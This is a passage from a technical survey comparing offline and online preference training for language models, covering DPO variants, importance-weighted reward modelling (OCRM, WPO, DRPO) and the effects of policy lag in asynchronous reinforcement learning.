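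Swamy and colleagues prove a stronger statement for an idealised case. Suppose the reward model can represent exactly the same rewards as DPO's implicit reward. Fitting it to the comparisons then gives $\beta\log(\hat\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, where $\hat\pi$ is the policy that DPO would have found. Putting this reward into the penalised objective gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\!\left[\beta\log\frac{\hat\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right] - \beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) = -\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\hat\pi)$$

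The right-hand side is highest when $\pi = \hat\pi$, so reinforcement learning only recovers the DPO policy. This holds for any number of comparisons and any coverage, as long as the policy class contains the exact optimum and both methods find it.

Real training must break one of these assumptions. One possible cause of the gap is coverage, since offline methods need stored data that cover more of the possible responses than online methods need. Swamy and colleagues accept that coverage contributes, but they found a gap even when both methods used the same regulariser. They also tested whether redundant fresh pairs make optimisation easier, but nearly tripling the number of prompts for fresh pairs barely changed the win rate.

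Their explanation is that judging a response is often simpler than writing one. A reward model can judge a route through a maze by checking only that it reaches the exit without crossing a wall, while a policy has to learn the right direction at every junction. Neural networks tend to learn simple rules from fewer examples, so the reward model can get closer to the truth than a policy trained on the same comparisons. Reinforcement learning then uses computation to turn the rule into a policy. With enough comparisons, offline training would learn the right behaviour everywhere and the gap would close.

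Some evidence suggests that online training has an advantage when responses are easier to judge than to write. Explicit reward models predicted held-out comparisons better than implicit ones of the same size, and were better at picking the best of many responses. A reward model much smaller than the policy picked almost as well as one the same size as the policy, which suggests that good summaries are easy to recognise. When Swamy and colleagues made judging and writing about equally hard, the advantage of online training nearly disappeared. It was about 1 point with two-word summaries, and there was none when the reward was ROUGE-L, which measures word overlap with a human-written summary of the same post.

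But the results of both tests have other explanations. A stored dataset can cover two-word summaries far better than full ones, so the coverage theory also predicts a small gap. In the ROUGE-L test, the reward model may have been inaccurate because its input doesn't include the human summary.

Another experiment by Swamy and colleagues bears more directly on staleness. They replaced the original comparisons, which came from many different policies, with pairs written by the SFT policy and labelled by GPT-4o. A round of online DPO starting from the SFT policy then only roughly matched offline DPO. But a round starting from the offline-trained policy still improved that policy, and by that point the stored pairs came from an earlier policy. They use this experiment to argue against the idea that reward models make better use of varied data than policies do, but we would also expect this pattern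 if staleness mattered.

### Separating the reward model from the fresh responses

Zhang, Zhou and Cai (2026), in *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*, attribute much of this gap to the explicit preference model, a separate network that estimates the probability that one response beats another. They used Pythia models with 1.4 and 2.8 billion parameters, 4,700 training prompts from Anthropic's dialogue data, and a 7-billion-parameter gold reward model. Iterative DPO ran for three rounds, each with a third of the prompts. In each round, the policy generated eight responses per prompt, and the preference model picked the best and worst as the new pair.

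The explicit model started from the same SFT checkpoint as the policies. Its probabilities were closer to the gold model's than those implied by DPO, and it was more accurate at finding the best and worst of 2 to 16 new responses. Its learning rate was ten times that of the policies, which may account for part of this difference. However, the two forms still differed in a separate test with equal learning rates. When Zhang and colleagues assigned the training labels at random, DPO memorised nearly all of them, while the explicit model stayed at chance. In the smaller Pythia, the explicit model scores a response with an output layer of about 2,000 parameters, compared with 103 million in the policy's output layer.

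The explicit model was also useful when its form could not match the true preferences exactly. When another language model's verdicts were treated as the truth, the explicit model was right 82.4 percent of the time, compared with 68.3 percent for a language model fine-tuned as a judge and 52.2 percent for one that was only prompted.

If the explicit model is so important, it should help even without fresh responses. Zhang and colleagues built an offline method on this idea, called Distilled Preference Probability Policy Optimization (DP3O). DPO treats each label as certain. DP3O replaces that certainty with a target probability

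$$q = \alpha + (1-\alpha)\,\hat p$$

where $\hat p$ is the explicit model's probability for the preferred response and $\alpha$ sets how much the original label counts. The loss is $-q\log p_\theta - (1-q)\log(1-p_\theta)$, where $p_\theta = \sigma(\beta\rho_\theta)$ is the probability that the policy implies. If $\hat p = 0.7$ and $\alpha = 0.5$, the target is 85 percent. Training then stops widening the gap $\rho_\theta$ once the policy reaches 85 percent, whereas DPO would widen it forever. Like DPO's loss, this one cannot prevent both responses from losing probability.

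The table gives the results for the larger Pythia, averaged over comparisons with the SFT model's responses and with the dataset's preferred responses.

| | Stored responses | Fresh responses |
|---|---|---|
| No explicit model | 63.3% (DPO) | 66.8% (iterative DPO, labels from the implicit reward) |
| Explicit model's probabilities | 68.0% (DP3O) | 74.3% (iterative DP3O) |

Fresh responses add 3.5 points without the explicit model and 6.3 points with it. They account for between a third and slightly more than half of the total 11-point gain, depending on which change comes first. With about 2,500 test prompts, each win rate has a standard error of roughly 1 point, so these shares are approximate.

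Standard iterative DPO, which treats the explicit model's verdicts as certain labels, reached 72.7 percent, and DP3O closed about half of the gap between offline and iterative DPO. DP3O trained in 1.55 hours, 42 percent less time than iterative DPO (2.67 hours) but more than offline DPO (0.92 hours). On an 8-billion-parameter Llama-3, DP3O's gain over DPO was small, at 19.3 against 18.2 percent on AlpacaEval 2 after adjustment for length. Without that adjustment, there was no gain.

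Fresh responses can also make a bad preference model more harmful. When Zhang and colleagues flipped 45 percent of the stored labels, iterative DPO fell to 11.3 percent, compared with 37.6 percent for offline DPO and 39.9 percent for DP3O. Picking the highest and lowest of eight scores selects for the preference model's errors, and each round then trains the policy on them. With 30 percent of labels flipped, iterative DPO still beat offline DPO, but DP3O beat both.

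### When stored responses work better

Stored data can outperform fresh data even with an accurate evaluator. In *Is On-Policy Data Always the Best Choice*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) trained five models with DPO for two rounds, using either stored responses from UltraFeedback or fresh ones in each round. They labelled both kinds of pair with PairRM, a preference model whose judgments they treated as the truth. The fresh pairs therefore contained new information about the evaluator's preferences, unlike those in the experiments above.

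The table shows the change in length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2, in points. The second round shown follows a first round on stored pairs. The boundary score is the share of direct comparisons in which PairRM ranks the model's own responses above the stored ones.

| Model | Boundary score at start | Round 1, stored | Round 1, fresh | Boundary score before round 2 | Round 2, stored | Round 2, fresh |
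|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 0.62 | +3.1 | +9.5 | 0.66 | +0.1 | +12.8 |
| Zephyr-7B (SFT) | 0.40 | +12.7 | +5.6 | 0.66 | +3.0 | +12.5 |
| Phi-2 (2.7B) | 0.23 | +0.2 | −1.6 | 0.25 | +0.5 | −1.1 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.35 | +1.8 | −0.6 | 0.47 | +2.0 | +0.4 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.22 | −0.5 | −0.8 | 0.26 | +1.2 | +0.7 |

Sun and colleagues explain the pattern by dividing alignment into two stages. In the preference injection stage, the model has not yet learned the evaluator's preferences and rarely produces responses that match them, so it benefits from diverse pairs. In the preference fine-tuning stage, it can generate good responses itself and benefits from higher-quality pairs. They place the boundary between the stages at a score of 0.5. Zephyr crossed it after one round of training on stored pairs, and a different choice of data then worked better.

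The rule also failed in one case. After a first round on fresh pairs, Zephyr's score was 0.58, but stored pairs then raised its win rate by 8.5 points, while fresh pairs raised it by only 5.5. For the three weakest models, the rule always picked the better data, but many of the differences are around a point or less on a benchmark with 805 prompts. A model's stage also depends on the data, so the same model could be in different stages with different archives.

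To separate response quality from source, Sun and colleagues also trained Zephyr on pairs written by Llama-3. These responses were better than the stored ones but less diverse. In the first round, Llama-3's pairs added 5.4 points, about the same as Zephyr's own pairs and much less than the stored pairs. After a round on stored pairs, Llama-3's pairs added 8.6 points, compared with 3.0 for more stored pairs and 12.5 for Zephyr's own. Llama-3's responses were off-policy for Zephyr, so more than half of the advantage of fresh over stored pairs in that round did not depend on Zephyr writing the responses.

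The boundary score gives less reason to store a model's own earlier responses than to store those of a stronger model. A small model can learn from the GPT-4 responses in UltraFeedback because they are better than its own. But if a model has improved since it wrote the stored responses, its new ones will win most comparisons, and the score will favour fresh pairs.

### How much freshness contributes

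The explanations conflict less than they appear to. Tang and colleagues found that a policy's accuracy at classifying the stored pairs hardly predicted its win rate. Their offline policies reached 60 to 70 percent accuracy, while their online policies stayed slightly below 50 percent but wrote better responses. Zhang and colleagues can still be right that accuracy is important, because they measured the accuracy of the model that labels the pairs, not the policy that learns from them.

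The information argument is also consistent with fresh responses helping. It limits what any method can learn from the stored comparisons, but offline DPO evidently learns less than that limit allows. In the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, fresh responses helped even when the labels came from the policy's own implicit reward and so added no new information.

The accounts disagree about how much timing matters. In the shuffling test, the mismatch between policy and responses explained most of the gap on most datasets with the IPO loss, but almost none of it with the imitation loss. The DP3O results attribute between a third and slightly more than half of the gap to fresh responses. Staleness therefore probably explains a substantial part of the gap for contrastive losses, especially when the best responses are rare under the reference policy. A weak implicit reward is a separate cause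 that fresh responses alone do not remove.

These estimates cover only the age of the responses. In the online runs by Tang and colleagues, the preference model became less accurate as the policy moved away from the stored pairs, so an increasingly outdated model was judging the fresh responses. New labels might have widened the gap. The experiment by Sun and colleagues, where the evaluator labelled the fresh pairs directly, gives some idea of how large the gap could be. Two rounds on fresh comparisons raised Llama-3-8B-Instruct's win rate from 24.6 to 44.5 percent, compared with 27.8 percent after two rounds on stored ones.

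## Reweighting stored comparisons to match the current policy

Developers who can't afford new comparisons can refit the reward model to the old ones, giving more weight to the pairs that the current policy would be likely to generate. Importance weighting can set these weights using only the probability of each stored response under the old and current policies.

### The weight of a pair

For a stored comparison, someone picks a prompt, the behaviour policy $\pi_b$ writes two responses independently, and an evaluator chooses one. If the current policy had written the responses instead, only the two response probabilities would differ. The importance weight of the pair is therefore the product of two ratios:

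$$w(x,y_w,y_l) = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_b(y_w\mid x)}\cdot\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_b(y_l\mid x)}$$

Multiplying each pair's loss by $w$ makes the average loss on the old pairs equal, in expectation, to the loss on the current policy's pairs.

In the three-response example, the new policy produces response A a tenth as often as the old one, B equally often, and C ten times as often. The weights are therefore 0.1 for AB, 1 for AC and 10 for BC. Multiplying the old coefficients of 0.225, 0.05 and 0.0225 by these weights gives the new policy's coefficients of 0.0225, 0.05 and 0.225. The weighted fit is $\phi \approx -0.19$, the same as the fit to unlimited fresh comparisons.

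With limited data, the weighted fit is much noisier. A common measure of the loss is the effective sample size:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\big(\sum_i w_i\big)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

Of 1,000 stored pairs, about 545 contain two different responses: 450 AB, 50 AC and 45 BC. With the exact weights, these 545 pairs have an effective sample size of only about 65, because the 45 BC pairs carry 83 percent of the total weight. The standard error of $\phi$ is about 0.20, compared with 0.08 for 1,000 fresh pairs. Since the correct value is only $-0.19$, the weighted fit would give $\phi$ the wrong sign roughly one time in six.

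Capping the weights, or flattening them by raising each one to a power between 0 and 1, reduces this noise but adds some bias.

| Weights for AB, AC and BC | $\phi$ with unlimited data | New policy's unequal pairs in the right order | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| None: 1, 1, 1 | 0.68 | 17% | 545 |
| Exact: 0.1, 1, 10 | −0.19 | 83% | 65 |
| Capped: 0.1, 1, 2.72 | 0.08 | 17% | 122 |
| Square roots: 0.32, 1, 3.2 | 0.23 | 17% | 205 |

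Capping and flattening both move $\phi$ in the right direction, but not far enough to change the ranking.

### Why long responses are harder

The ratio for a whole response is the product of the ratios for its tokens. If the current policy makes each token 5 percent more likely, a response of 200 tokens has a ratio of $1.05^{200}$, or about 17,000. A pair of such responses has a weight of about 300 million. If each token becomes 5 percent less likely instead, the ratio for one response is about 0.00004.

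*Rethinking Importance Sampling in LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) shows that a policy update for a single token needs the product only up to that token. But an evaluator compares complete responses, so a comparison's weight has to include every token.

The KL divergence puts a limit on how much data can survive exact weighting. For a large dataset of $n$ comparisons, $n_{\text{eff}}/n$ approaches $1/\mathbb{E}_{\pi_b}[w^2]$. If the current policy is $K$ nats from the behaviour policy, then

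$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_b}[w^2] = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta}[w] \;\ge\; e^{\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta}[\log w]} = e^{2K}$$

The inequality is Jensen's, and the factor of 2 appears because each of the two responses contributes $K$ nats. Exact weighting therefore leaves at most $n e^{-2K}$ effective comparisons. For a dataset of 278,000 comparisons, this limit is 38,000 when $K$ is 1 nat and 13 when $K$ is 5 nats. At 10 nats it is far below one, so the data almost certainly lack the pairs that would dominate the average. RLHF runs on summaries often reach tens of nats, so exact weights can't work there, and practical methods have to modify the weights.

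### Off-policy corrected reward modelling

Ackermann and colleagues apply pair weights to the reward model in a method they call Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling (OCRM). It has four steps:

1. Fit a reward model to the SFT policy's comparisons without weights.
2. Train the policy against this reward model with PPO for 100,000 responses.
3. Compute the weight of every stored pair under the current policy, and refit the reward model with these weights.
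4. Move the reference for the KL penalty to the current policy, reset PPO's optimiser and its value network (which predicts the average reward on a prompt), and return to step 2.

The theory requires a refit after every policy update, which would be far too slow. In the experiments, refitting less often also produced better policies, perhaps because the value network is inaccurate just after a reset. A full run with two refits took 653 minutes, compared with 549 for ordinary PPO.

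They prove an error bound for the exact weights. Let $\tilde\phi$ be the weighted fit to $N$ comparisons, and $\phi_{\text{new}}$ the best parameters for the current policy $\pi_i$. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\mathcal{L}_{\pi_i}(\tilde\phi) - \mathcal{L}_{\pi_i}(\phi_{\text{new}}) \;\le\; 4W\,\mathfrak{R}_N + W C\sqrt{\frac{2}{N}\ln\frac{2}{\delta}}$$

Here $W$ is the largest possible weight, $C$ is the largest possible loss on one pair, and $\mathfrak{R}_N$ (the Rademacher complexity) measures how easily the reward model could fit random labels. Both terms shrink to zero as $N$ grows, so the weighted fit is consistent, unlike the unweighted one. But both are proportional to $W$. With $C = 5$, 278,000 comparisons and 95 percent confidence, the second term is 0.026 for $W = 1$ and 2.6 for $W = 100$. The bound for $W = 100$ is useless, because a reward model that gives both responses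 equal probability has a loss of only 0.69.

The experiments used the gold reward model both to label the data and to evaluate the results. The table shows how often this model scored the policy's response higher than the dataset's reference response.

| Task and policy | DPO | PPO or GRPO | OCRM, two stages | OCRM, three stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 43.7% | 62.9% | 71.4% | 73.6% |
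| Summaries, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 76.1% | 80.5% | 87.7% | 89.6% |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 64.8% | 47.3% | 63.4% | 75.4% |
| Summaries, Pythia 6.9B | 70.3% | 64.9% | 78.6% | 79.8% |
| Chat, Pythia 1B | 12.4% | 21.3% | 25.3% | 24.5% |
| Chat, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 67.6% | 66.1% | 68.5% | 69.5% |

The first row averages three runs, and the others are single runs. The gains are large for summaries and small for chat. When GPT-4.1 nano replaced the gold model as labeller and judge for summaries, the win rate was 57.0 percent with PPO and 70.4 percent with three stages of OCRM.

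### How much of the gain comes from the weights?

OCRM changes more than the reward model, so Ackermann and colleagues tested some of its parts separately, with one run each on Pythia 1B summaries.

| Method | Win rate |
|---|---|
| PPO | 59.6% |
| PPO with the value network and optimiser reset | 60.0% |
| PPO with the KL reference moved | 67.5% |
| OCRM, two stages | 68.6% |
| OCRM, three stages | 71.7% |

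Moving the KL reference accounts for 7.9 of the 9 points that two-stage OCRM gained. The remaining 1.1 points are well within the variation between runs, because the three-run averages for the same task have standard deviations of 2 to 3 points. Three-stage OCRM leads the moved reference by 4.2 points, which is more promising but still comes from single runs, and part of the lead may be due to the extra stage.

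The weights themselves were also extremely flat. In the main language experiments, the weight was

$$\left(\frac{p_{\text{new}}}{0.9\,p_{\text{old}} + 0.1\,p_{\text{new}}}\right)^{0.001}$$

where $p_{\text{new}}$ and $p_{\text{old}}$ are the probabilities of the pair under the two policies. The fraction can't exceed 10, so no weight could exceed $10^{0.001}$, or 1.0023. Without the mixture in the denominator, the power of 0.001 would still shrink a log weight of 100 to 0.1, giving a weight of 1.105. A log weight of $-100$ becomes 0.905. Using 0.905 for AB and 1.105 for BC in the three-response example would move $\phi$ only from 0.68 to 0.65, when the full correction takes it to $-0.19$.

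If the weights caused the gain, we might expect stronger weights to change it. In the paper's appendix, two-stage OCRM without the mixture had win rates of 74.3, 70.0, 74.3 and 72.2 percent with powers of 0.001, 0.003, 0.01 and 0.03, compared with 64.4 percent for PPO. The win rates show no trend, although a power of 0.03 turns a log weight of 100 into a weight of 20. The appendix also describes a power of 0.001 as roughly taking the geometric mean of the token ratios in responses of 106 tokens. A geometric mean would require a power of 1/106, or about 0.009, so the weights in the main experiments were much flatter than this description suggests.

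The appendix has no run with a power of zero, which would refit the reward model without weights but keep everything else the same. Even an unweighted refit could help if it makes different random errors from the first reward model, because the policy has learned to exploit only the first model's errors. Several runs with powers of 0, 0.001 and 0.01, all with the same moved reference, would largely show how much the weights contribute. For now, the language results are weak evidence both for importance weighting and for the claim that misspecified reward models cause much of the overoptimization.

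Two later papers explain the moved reference without involving weights. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, connect it to sharp peaks in the learned reward. If a reward model gives two nearly identical responses very different scores, and true quality can't change that abruptly, at least one score must be wrong. They found that moving the reference leads training to flatter regions, where the reward model is more accurate. Their proof that flatness improves accuracy assumes continuous actions and a Gaussian policy, so for language models the support is experimental.

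*A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) shows that a moving reference can help even when the reward is exactly right. With a fixed reference, the policy can get close to the optimum only if the KL penalty is weak. Training may then make the best response extremely rare before its probability recovers. In one constructed case, the initial policy gives the best response at least one time in six, but basic policy-gradient training takes exponentially many steps to reach a near-optimal policy. Moving the reference allows a strong penalty at each stage without tying the final policy to the initial one. A policy that improves after the reference moves is therefore not evidence that the reward model has improved.

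### Importance-sampled DPO

Nguyen and colleagues apply the pair weight to DPO directly. They assume that the reference policy wrote the responses, and minimise

$$-\,\mathbb{E}\!\left[\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}\cdot\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\;\log\sigma(\beta\rho_\theta)\right]$$

If the reference policy can produce every response that the current policy can, the reweighted loss equals the DPO loss on fresh pairs, and the squared term in its expansion again acts as a KL penalty. The proof that this term acts as a penalty treats the weight as a constant when taking the gradient. If training also differentiated through the weight, the policy could reduce the loss by making every stored response unlikely.

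If both responses become ten times rarer, the DPO loss stays the same, but the pair's weight falls to 0.01, so the pair then has little influence on the policy.

To limit the variance, Nguyen and colleagues describe capping the weight at a constant $\epsilon$, which means using $\min(w,\epsilon)$. The printed formula is $\max(w,\epsilon)$, probably a misprint, because it would raise small weights to $\epsilon$ and leave large ones unchanged. In their summarisation experiments, $\log\epsilon = 1$ worked best, with a win rate of about 92 percent. This is a cap of 2.72, the value in the table for the three-response example.

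They trained Llama-3.2-3B with a gold reward model as the judge. Under a weak KL constraint ($\beta = 0.01$), several other methods peaked after 30 to 40 percent of the data and then declined. The weighted version kept improving or stayed level, and its KL divergence settled at about 30 nats (a square root of about 5.5).

At that distance, the limit of $e^{-2K}$ leaves essentially no effective data, so the method can't accurately reproduce the loss on fresh pairs. It more likely works by slowing changes to the policy. Nguyen and colleagues report that the average ratio $\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}}$ on the data fell during training, which they compare to early stopping. Over all responses from the reference policy, this average is always exactly 1, so a fall on the stored responses suggests that probability has moved to responses outside the dataset. The weights slow this movement but provide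 no information about the quality of those responses.

The gains on dialogue were smaller. On Anthropic's helpful and harmless dataset, the win rate against the preferred responses rose from 71.1 to 74.0 percent, averaged over three runs. With UltraFeedback as the training data, the win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 5.8 to 6.3 percent, while $\chi$PO, a competing method with a stronger penalty, reached 6.9 percent. The responses in both datasets came from other models, so the reference policy in the weights' denominator wasn't the behaviour policy, and the weights weren't true importance weights.

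### Weights without a behaviour policy

Weighted Preference Optimization (WPO) avoids the denominator. In *WPO*, Zhou, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) imagine drawing infinitely many pairs from the current policy and keeping only those in the dataset. Each stored pair would then appear in proportion to $\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)\,\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)$, so they use this product as the weight in the DPO loss.

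This argument doesn't account for how the pairs entered the dataset. If the old policy generated them, the responses it produces most often are already common there, and the weights don't correct for this. As Ackermann and colleagues point out, the weights are exact only if the behaviour policy sampled every response with equal probability. In the three-response example, they produce $\phi \approx 0.22$ instead of $-0.19$. They would produce the correct value if the old policy had generated A, B and C equally often.

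In practice, Zhou and colleagues replace the probability of a whole response with a geometric mean over its tokens, which keeps the weights in a usable range. They also adjust for the policy's confidence by dividing each token's probability $p_t$ by $\bar p_t$, the average probability of a token drawn from the policy at that position. For a response of $T$ tokens, the weight is

$$w = \Big(\prod_{t=1}^{T} \frac{p_t}{\bar p_t}\Big)^{1/T}$$

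If the policy gives three possible tokens probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, then $\bar p_t = 0.6^2 + 0.3^2 + 0.1^2 = 0.46$, and the tokens' scores are 1.30, 0.65 and 0.22. Text that the policy itself would write therefore gets a weight near 1, whether or not the policy is confident.

Mistral-7B trained on UltraFeedback had a length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 of 20.6 percent with DPO and 24.4 percent with WPO. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the rates were 28.2 and 33.8 percent. These are averages of five runs, with standard deviations of 0.5 to 1.4 points. Without the confidence adjustment, Mistral-7B reached only 22.0 percent.

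The weights seem to help mainly by stopping DPO from pushing down responses that the policy already hardly ever gives. In a further test, weighting pairs only by the rejected response worked about as well as the full method, but weighting only by the preferred response was usually worse than DPO. Both weights should matter if the main benefit were matching the current policy's distribution.

The gains have been less consistent elsewhere. In Ackermann and colleagues' results, WPO is ahead of DPO in three of six settings and behind in the other three, although they describe it as a consistent improvement. *Does Expert Supervision Improve Text-to-Speech?* (Vu, Zhao and Wang, 2026) tested WPO on a speech model, with human recordings as the preferred responses and the model's own output as the rejected ones. The table shows the share of words a speech recogniser got wrong, which was 3.9 percent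 before training.

| | $\beta = 0.1$ | $\beta = 0.01$ |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 4.6% | 29.8% |
| WPO | 4.8% | 25.6% |

Two other losses that act on the preferred and rejected responses separately stayed between 3.7 and 3.8 percent. When the preferred responses were this far from the model's own, changing the loss helped much more than changing the weights. Zhou and colleagues also acknowledge that WPO doesn't close the gap to training on fresh pairs.

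### Combining weights with a preference model

A doubly robust estimator uses stored comparisons to correct a preference model's errors. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models*, use one to estimate the probability $p$ that a response from the current policy beats one from the behaviour policy. A preference model $\hat g(y,y')$ predicts the chance that $y$ beats $y'$. Let $z$ be 1 if the evaluator preferred $y_1$ to $y_2$, and 0 otherwise. With $v(y) = \pi_\theta(y\mid x)/\pi_b(y\mid x)$, the estimate can be written as

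$$\hat p = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta,\;y'\sim\pi_b}\big[\hat g(y,y')\big] + \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{stored}}\big[(v(y_1) - v(y_2))\,(z - \hat g(y_1,y_2))\big]$$

The first term is the preference model's own estimate. The second measures its errors on stored comparisons and reweights them to the current policy.

In the three-response example, the reward model fitted to old comparisons predicts that the new policy beats the old one 64 percent of the time, but the true figure is 55 percent. With exact weights and enough data, the second term is $-0.09$, which removes the error even though the reward model can't represent the true preferences.

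The second term averages zero if the preference model is right, whatever the weights are, and it cancels the preference model's error if the weights are right. When both are wrong, the bias is at most proportional to the product of their errors, so two small errors cause a much smaller bias. The estimate also needs the ratio for only one response at a time, because the opponent still comes from the behaviour policy. For the 200-token response above, the ratio is 17,000, compared with a pair weight of 300 million.

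Xu and colleagues tested the estimator on film reviews, where they knew both the true preferences and the behaviour policy. With enough data, the estimator was still accurate when they replaced either the preference model with random numbers or the behaviour policy with a model that had not been fine-tuned, but not when they replaced both.

The training method, DRPO, maximizes the policy's estimated chance of winning, with a KL penalty. It substantially outperformed PPO and DPO on summaries. On dialogue, the version with a Bradley-Terry preference model beat PPO in 57 percent of comparisons but roughly matched DPO. DRPO samples from the current policy during training, so it saves labels but not generation time.

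The theory assumes that the ratios have a fixed upper limit, and in practice Xu and colleagues clip them. Clipping doesn't matter if the preference model is correct, but it prevents the second term from fully correcting a wrong one. The guarantee is therefore weakest when the policy has moved far and the preference model is poor.

### What each method must know about the old policy

| Method | What it weights | What it needs from the behaviour policy |
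|---|---|---|
| OCRM (Ackermann and colleagues) | Reward-model loss, by both ratios | Probability of every stored response |
| Importance-sampled DPO (Nguyen and colleagues) | DPO loss, by both ratios | Probability of every stored response, assumed to equal the reference policy's |
| WPO (Zhou and colleagues) | DPO loss, by the current policy's probabilities | Nothing |
| DRPO (Xu and colleagues) | Preference model's errors, by one ratio at a time | Probability of every stored response, or an estimate |

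These requirements are easy to meet if developers generated the data with their own SFT model and kept that model. They are much harder to meet for public datasets, which often mix responses from many models, some available only through an interface that doesn't return probabilities. Xu and colleagues suggest estimating a missing behaviour policy by fine-tuning a model on the stored responses. But small errors multiply across tokens, so if the estimate is wrong by 1 percent per token in the same direction, the ratio for a 200-token response is wrong by a factor of about 7.

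Two 2026 papers avoid ratios. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* gives the reward model the policy's current hidden states as an additional input, so the reward scores can change as the policy does. *Score Centering Stabilizes Off-policy Reinforcement Learning* replaces the ratio with an additive correction, but it applies this correction to policy updates, not to fitting a reward model on stored comparisons.

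## Updating a policy on responses from its earlier versions

Updating a policy on old responses can introduce bias even when every reward is correct. Most of the recent experiments on this problem use automatically checked rewards, such as whether the final answer to a mathematics problem is right. These experiments have no reward model that could go stale, so they isolate the bias in the policy update. Fewer studies examine how this bias combines with the errors of a learned reward.

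### Where lag comes from

Asynchronous training runs generation and training on separate processors, so the hardware doesn't sit idle while the slowest responses finish. The wait is longest for agents that use tools. Zheng, Zhao and Chen (2026) note in *Prosperity Before Collapse* that generating responses to even a small batch of software-repair tasks can take more than 100 minutes. Generation and training also run best on different software. In a test by Noukhovitch and colleagues, a specialised generation library was 12 times as fast as a standard training library at generating short texts with a 7-billion-parameter model.

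In *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?*, Li, Ling and colleagues (2026) measured 26 seconds per training step with asynchronous training and 97 seconds with synchronous training on the same number of processors. Lambert writes that refreshing the copy of the model that generates responses less often makes it easier to spread a run over several data centres.

Training on responses from earlier versions of a policy introduces lag, the number of policy updates between generating a response and training on it. Lag builds up while the model writes a response and while the finished response waits in a queue. Suppose version 10 of a policy writes the first half of a response, version 12 writes the second half, and the response then waits until the policy reaches version 17. Its tokens lag by an average of 6 updates, 1 from generation and 5 from waiting.

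Some systems cap the lag. *DORA* (2026) admits only rollouts at most $K$ versions old. A tight cap makes processors wait again. He, Jin and colleagues (2026) also warn in *Asynchronous LLM Post-Training* that discarding rollouts by age removes mainly long responses. Li and colleagues instead discard rollouts only when the queue grows too long. When choosing which to discard, their method gives less weight to generation lag if the updated policy assigns the text about the same probability as before. On six mathematics benchmarks, Qwen3-8B averaged 41.3 percent with this method, 36.3 percent with unfiltered asynchronous training and 41.1 percent with synchronous training.

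### What clipped ratios correct and what they leave biased

PPO and GRPO correct for lag one token at a time. For token $t$ of a response, the ratio between the current policy and the behaviour policy is

$$\rho_t = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_b(y_t\mid x, y_{<t})}$$

and training maximises the average over tokens of

$$\min\big(\rho_t A,\; \operatorname{clip}(\rho_t,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A\big)$$

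The clip function replaces any ratio outside the range with the nearest limit. PPO estimates the advantage $A$ with a value network. GRPO instead samples a group of responses to the same prompt and computes each response's advantage by subtracting the group's average reward from its reward and dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If one of eight responses is correct, its advantage is 2.65 and the advantage of each of the others is $-0.38$.

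With $\epsilon = 0.2$, a token in a good response stops contributing to the update once it is more than 20 percent more likely than when it was sampled, and a token in a bad response stops once it is more than 20 percent less likely. But a token in a bad response that has become five times as likely still contributes, and its gradient is multiplied by 5.

The ratio corrects the probability of the token itself, but not the probability of the text before it or the advantage, which depends on how the old policy finished its responses.

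Suppose a model first chooses plan X or plan Y and then carries it out. The old policy chose X 10 percent of the time and succeeded with it 20 percent of the time. The current policy chooses X half the time and succeeds with it 60 percent of the time. Both policies succeed with Y 40 percent of the time. X is now the better plan, but an update with unclipped token ratios uses the old success rates, 20 percent for X and 40 percent for Y, so it moves the policy towards Y.

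Clipping adds to the error in this example. The ratio is 5 for choosing X and 0.56 for choosing Y. Clipping removes the gradient on this choice from successes with X and failures with Y, but keeps the gradient from failures with X and successes with Y. The remaining gradients all push the policy back towards its old choice. Clipping thus keeps the policy near the one that generated the data, whether or not the policy has improved since.

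The ratio for the whole response would correct the error. For a success with X, it is $(0.5/0.1)\times(0.6/0.2) = 15$, which restores both the frequency of X and its current success rate. He and colleagues point out that whole-response ratios leave the policy gradient unbiased at any lag. But these ratios vary so widely that training has to limit them, which introduces bias. *BAPO* (2025) reports that as lag increased, GRPO clipped more tokens, its outputs lost variety faster, and training became less stable.

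### How much lag each algorithm tolerates with a learned reward

Noukhovitch and colleagues tested lag with a learned reward model, which makes their results more relevant to preference learning. They trained a 410-million-parameter Pythia model to summarise Reddit posts, and used a 6.7-billion-parameter gold model to provide labels and judge the summaries. They varied $N$, the number of small batches generated at a time, from 1 to 64. With $N = 64$, the model generated new responses only four times in 256 updates, and the lag reached 63 updates.

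PPO did best with $N = 1$ and almost as well with $N = 2$, then declined as $N$ grew. But all the PPO runs followed roughly the same curve of win rate against distance from the initial model, and lag only slowed the policy's progress along it. This suggests that lag weakened the updates without making overoptimization of the reward model worse.

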